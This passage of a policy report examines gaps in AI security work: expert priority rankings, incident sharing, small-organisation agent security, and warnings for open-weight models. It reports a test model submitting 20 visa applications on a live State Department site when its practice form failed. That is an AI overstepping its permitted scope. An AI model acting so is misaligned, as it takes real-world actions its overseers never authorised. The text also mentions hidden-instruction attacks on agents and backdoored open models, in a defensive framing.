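The workshop had seven people from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The table of participants has no category for universities, so it doesn't show whether any academics attended. Their absence would matter most for research projects, such as proving mathematically that an AI system can't take certain actions, because academics may disagree with the companies that want the results about how hard the projects are. Gekker and colleagues say they tried to invite people with diverse views, but accept that relying on professional networks may have biased the sample and that small groups make the scores sensitive to individual judgements.

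The search for existing work covered public sources and included informal enquiries about unpublished projects. It probably missed some work inside companies and intelligence agencies. Undercounting makes a secretive area look less worked on, and so more cost-effective, than it is. The researchers reply that the counts didn't affect the importance ranking and had the least influence of the three factors on the overall results. The first point is right, but outsiders can't check the second without the counts.

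Audits and red-teaming ranked second and third for cost-effectiveness. Irregular sells both, but the authors reply that the invited experts determined the ranking and that independent reviewers looked for bias.

The ranking works best as a shortlist. Anyone repeating the exercise should publish importance, effort and existing work in separate columns, and recalculate the ranking with each expert left out in turn. A project that stays near the top every time is a safer choice than one whose high rank depends on a single expert.

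### Three checks before declaring a gap

Work that nobody seems to do may be happening in secret. A public search would find President Trump's June 2026 order for classified tests of AI's cyber capabilities, discussed in Tech Policy Press' *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, but not the tests themselves. It is worth asking the responsible organisation whether it does the work, even if it can't give details. If it won't answer, the matrix should say "unknown". Secret work can still leave a gap for people who need the results but can't see them.

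Work that nobody seems to do may be done under another name. Protecting a model from tampering might be called "supply chain security", and preventing staff from stealing it might be called "insider risk". A search for the task itself, such as "verify a downloaded model", will find work that a search for "AI security" misses.

The work may also be unnecessary. A useful test is to describe a specific attack and ask whether an existing control would stop it. If ordinary password rules would stop it, a special AI programme may add little. The answer can differ between organisations, so a task may be a gap only for some of them.

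### Incident sharing between companies and government

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a disclosure process.

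Secrecy can be part of a gap, because developers can't defend themselves with intelligence they never see. Hersman (2026) argues in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that what the government knows about people trying to obtain and misuse dangerous AI capabilities stays classified. When officials made Anthropic withdraw two models in June, the two sides had no shared facts and had to improvise a procedure.

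Other information sharing happens under different names. In January 2025, CISA (2025) published voluntary procedures for exchanging information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. A group set up in July 2026 brings together AI developers and providers of essential services, but it deals with flaws that AI finds in other software, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). That is AI for security, so the group doesn't fill a gap in reporting attacks on AI systems.

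Companies in many industries share warnings through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. The government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI-ISAC, which Cybersecurity Dive says would be the first dedicated to a technology instead of an industry. The strongest case that a new centre is unnecessary comes from IT-ISAC, the technology industry's existing centre. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is just one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody has created a separate centre for phishing. IT-ISAC already has forums for AI threats, and says the government is free to share more through them.

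IT-ISAC has an interest in avoiding a rival, but its argument is convincing for attacks that merely use AI. The argument is weaker for attacks on models and for agents that exceed their instructions. A few developers have most of the relevant evidence, and a warning that makes sense to them may mean little to a bank's security team. Existing centres could still handle these cases if they hired people who understood both machine learning and security.

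The administration has made slow progress on the new centre. In February 2026, a CISA official told reporters that it was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" but gave no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

The gap is smaller than it would seem from the lack of an AI-ISAC, because some laws already require developers to report serious incidents to regulators. But there is still no dependable way to turn those reports into warnings for other developers and for victims, or to send government intelligence back to the companies. CISA or an existing ISAC could do both, using the reporting process that Michael is designing.

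Companies would also need legal protection. A 2015 law allows them to share technical information about cyber threats and shields them from some lawsuits. CNAS (2026), a think tank, says the administration's approach relies heavily on the cooperation this law makes possible. The law expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks without fearing legal consequences, but EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) found no new rule or protection. Renewing the law may not be enough, because it is unclear whether visa applications that a model made without being told to would count as information about a cyber threat.

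Congress could also make reporting compulsory. PYMNTS reports that Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in July on reporting high-risk incidents to the federal government, and Senator Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* aims to improve tracking of security and safety incidents. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute warns that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits, and prefers a narrower focus on critical incidents. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit, replies that a well-designed system reduces that risk, since companies in court have to show they acted reasonably. A law could accommodate both positions by requiring reports of the most serious incidents and protecting companies that voluntarily share near misses.

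### Security for small deployers

A clinic with 20 employees can now buy an agent that reads patients' messages and books appointments, but the clinic would struggle to follow most of the available security advice. CoSAI describes securing AI as a job for leaders, engineers, monitoring staff, compliance specialists and red teams. Yet many American local governments have fewer than five dedicated security employees, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026).

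That pilot is a good test of whether help already exists under another name. The Center for Internet Security (2026), a non-profit, announced in September that it would work with OpenAI to help state and local governments improve their defences. Participants will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses and decide which to fix first. This could be valuable to an overstretched council, but it uses AI to improve security rather than securing the AI the council already has. It also gives the council another AI system to protect, and CoSAI warns that every AI tool used for defence gives attackers another target.

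Suppliers may be doing some of the work without their customers seeing it. A software company can restrict what its agent may open, install updates automatically and watch for attacks on behalf of all its customers. A small buyer rarely has the time or expertise to check, so if a supplier hasn't said whether it does a task, that task should be marked "unknown" until someone asks.

Some small organisations don't need special measures. A shop that uses a chatbot to draft advertisements, without connecting it to customers' files, can probably rely on ordinary account security. The clinic needs more than that, because a message containing hidden instructions could reach an agent that has access to medical records. The gap depends less on size than on whether an organisation has given an agent access to something valuable without anyone who can supervise it.

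Current priorities are unlikely to fill this gap. Gekker and colleagues concentrate on the most capable AI, and even the resource hub they propose would include material on defending against hostile states. The proposed FRONTIER Act starts from the amount of computing used to train a model. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, estimates that its top tier would cover about five companies. Such rules may make the underlying models safer, but they don't cover which permissions a clinic should switch off.

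The companies that sell finished agents are best placed to do this work, because one safe default protects all their customers. They would have to ship agents with narrow permissions, explain in plain language what each extra permission exposes, and keep the product updated without the customer's help. Few will do this consistently while buyers can't tell safe products from unsafe ones. Large public buyers could change that by writing these requirements into their contracts and publishing the wording for small organisations to copy. National technical authorities could add a one-page checklist and a telephone number, which would probably help a clinic more than another long framework.

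### Open-weight models after release

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't recall them. People copy the model, train it further and build it into products under other names. If a researcher later finds a serious weakness, the developer can release a better version, but it can't install that version on anyone's machine and usually doesn't know who has the old one.

None of the 18 priority areas in Gekker and colleagues' agenda deals specifically with this problem. Two of the most important, confidential computing and tamper-proof hardware for weights, help keep weights secret, so they do little for weights that are already public. However, Daws reports that Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, included open-weight security in his advice to the White House task force. Developers of open models also belong to the July coordination group, although the government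 hasn't named them.

Supply chain security covers some of the necessary work. Hugging Face created Safetensors, a file format for storing and distributing models safely, and CoSAI has a project on establishing where a model came from and whether anyone has altered it. These efforts help users avoid tampered copies but don't address weaknesses in the original model that nobody knew about at release.

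Secret work can't fill much of this gap. An intelligence agency may know that a popular open model contains a backdoor, but the model's users are no safer until someone tells them.

Anyone can inspect, test and repair an open model's weights, which has real security value. Supporters of open models could argue that this makes a special programme unnecessary. Hugging Face's staff used a downloadable model to investigate the July break-in after commercial services blocked their requests, and a large bank can test and retrain its own copy. But a small company that bought a product containing the model may not know which model it is, so it can't act on a warning even if it sees one.

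The missing task is therefore to get warnings and fixes to the people who run copies. The original developer could keep a security contact and issue warnings for a stated period after release. Platforms that host models could post each warning on the pages of modified versions and notify people who had downloaded them. For this to work, anyone who publishes a modified model would have to name the original and its version, which hosting platforms could make a condition of uploading. Companies that sell products would also have to tell customers which model is inside, which buyers could require in their contracts. These steps would not reach someone who deliberately hides a copy, but most users have no reason to do so.

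### Which gap to fill first

Incident sharing should probably come first, because the other two depend on it. Without reports, nobody can tell which attacks small organisations face or which weaknesses in open models attackers exploit. Incident sharing also has an official in charge and a law about to expire, so a modest effort now could achieve more than a larger one next year.

Safe defaults for small deployers should come next. They need no new institution, and one large buyer could start by changing its contracts. Warnings for open models will take longer because they require records of modified copies that many publishers don't keep. Hosting platforms could begin with their most downloaded models and see how many users they reach.
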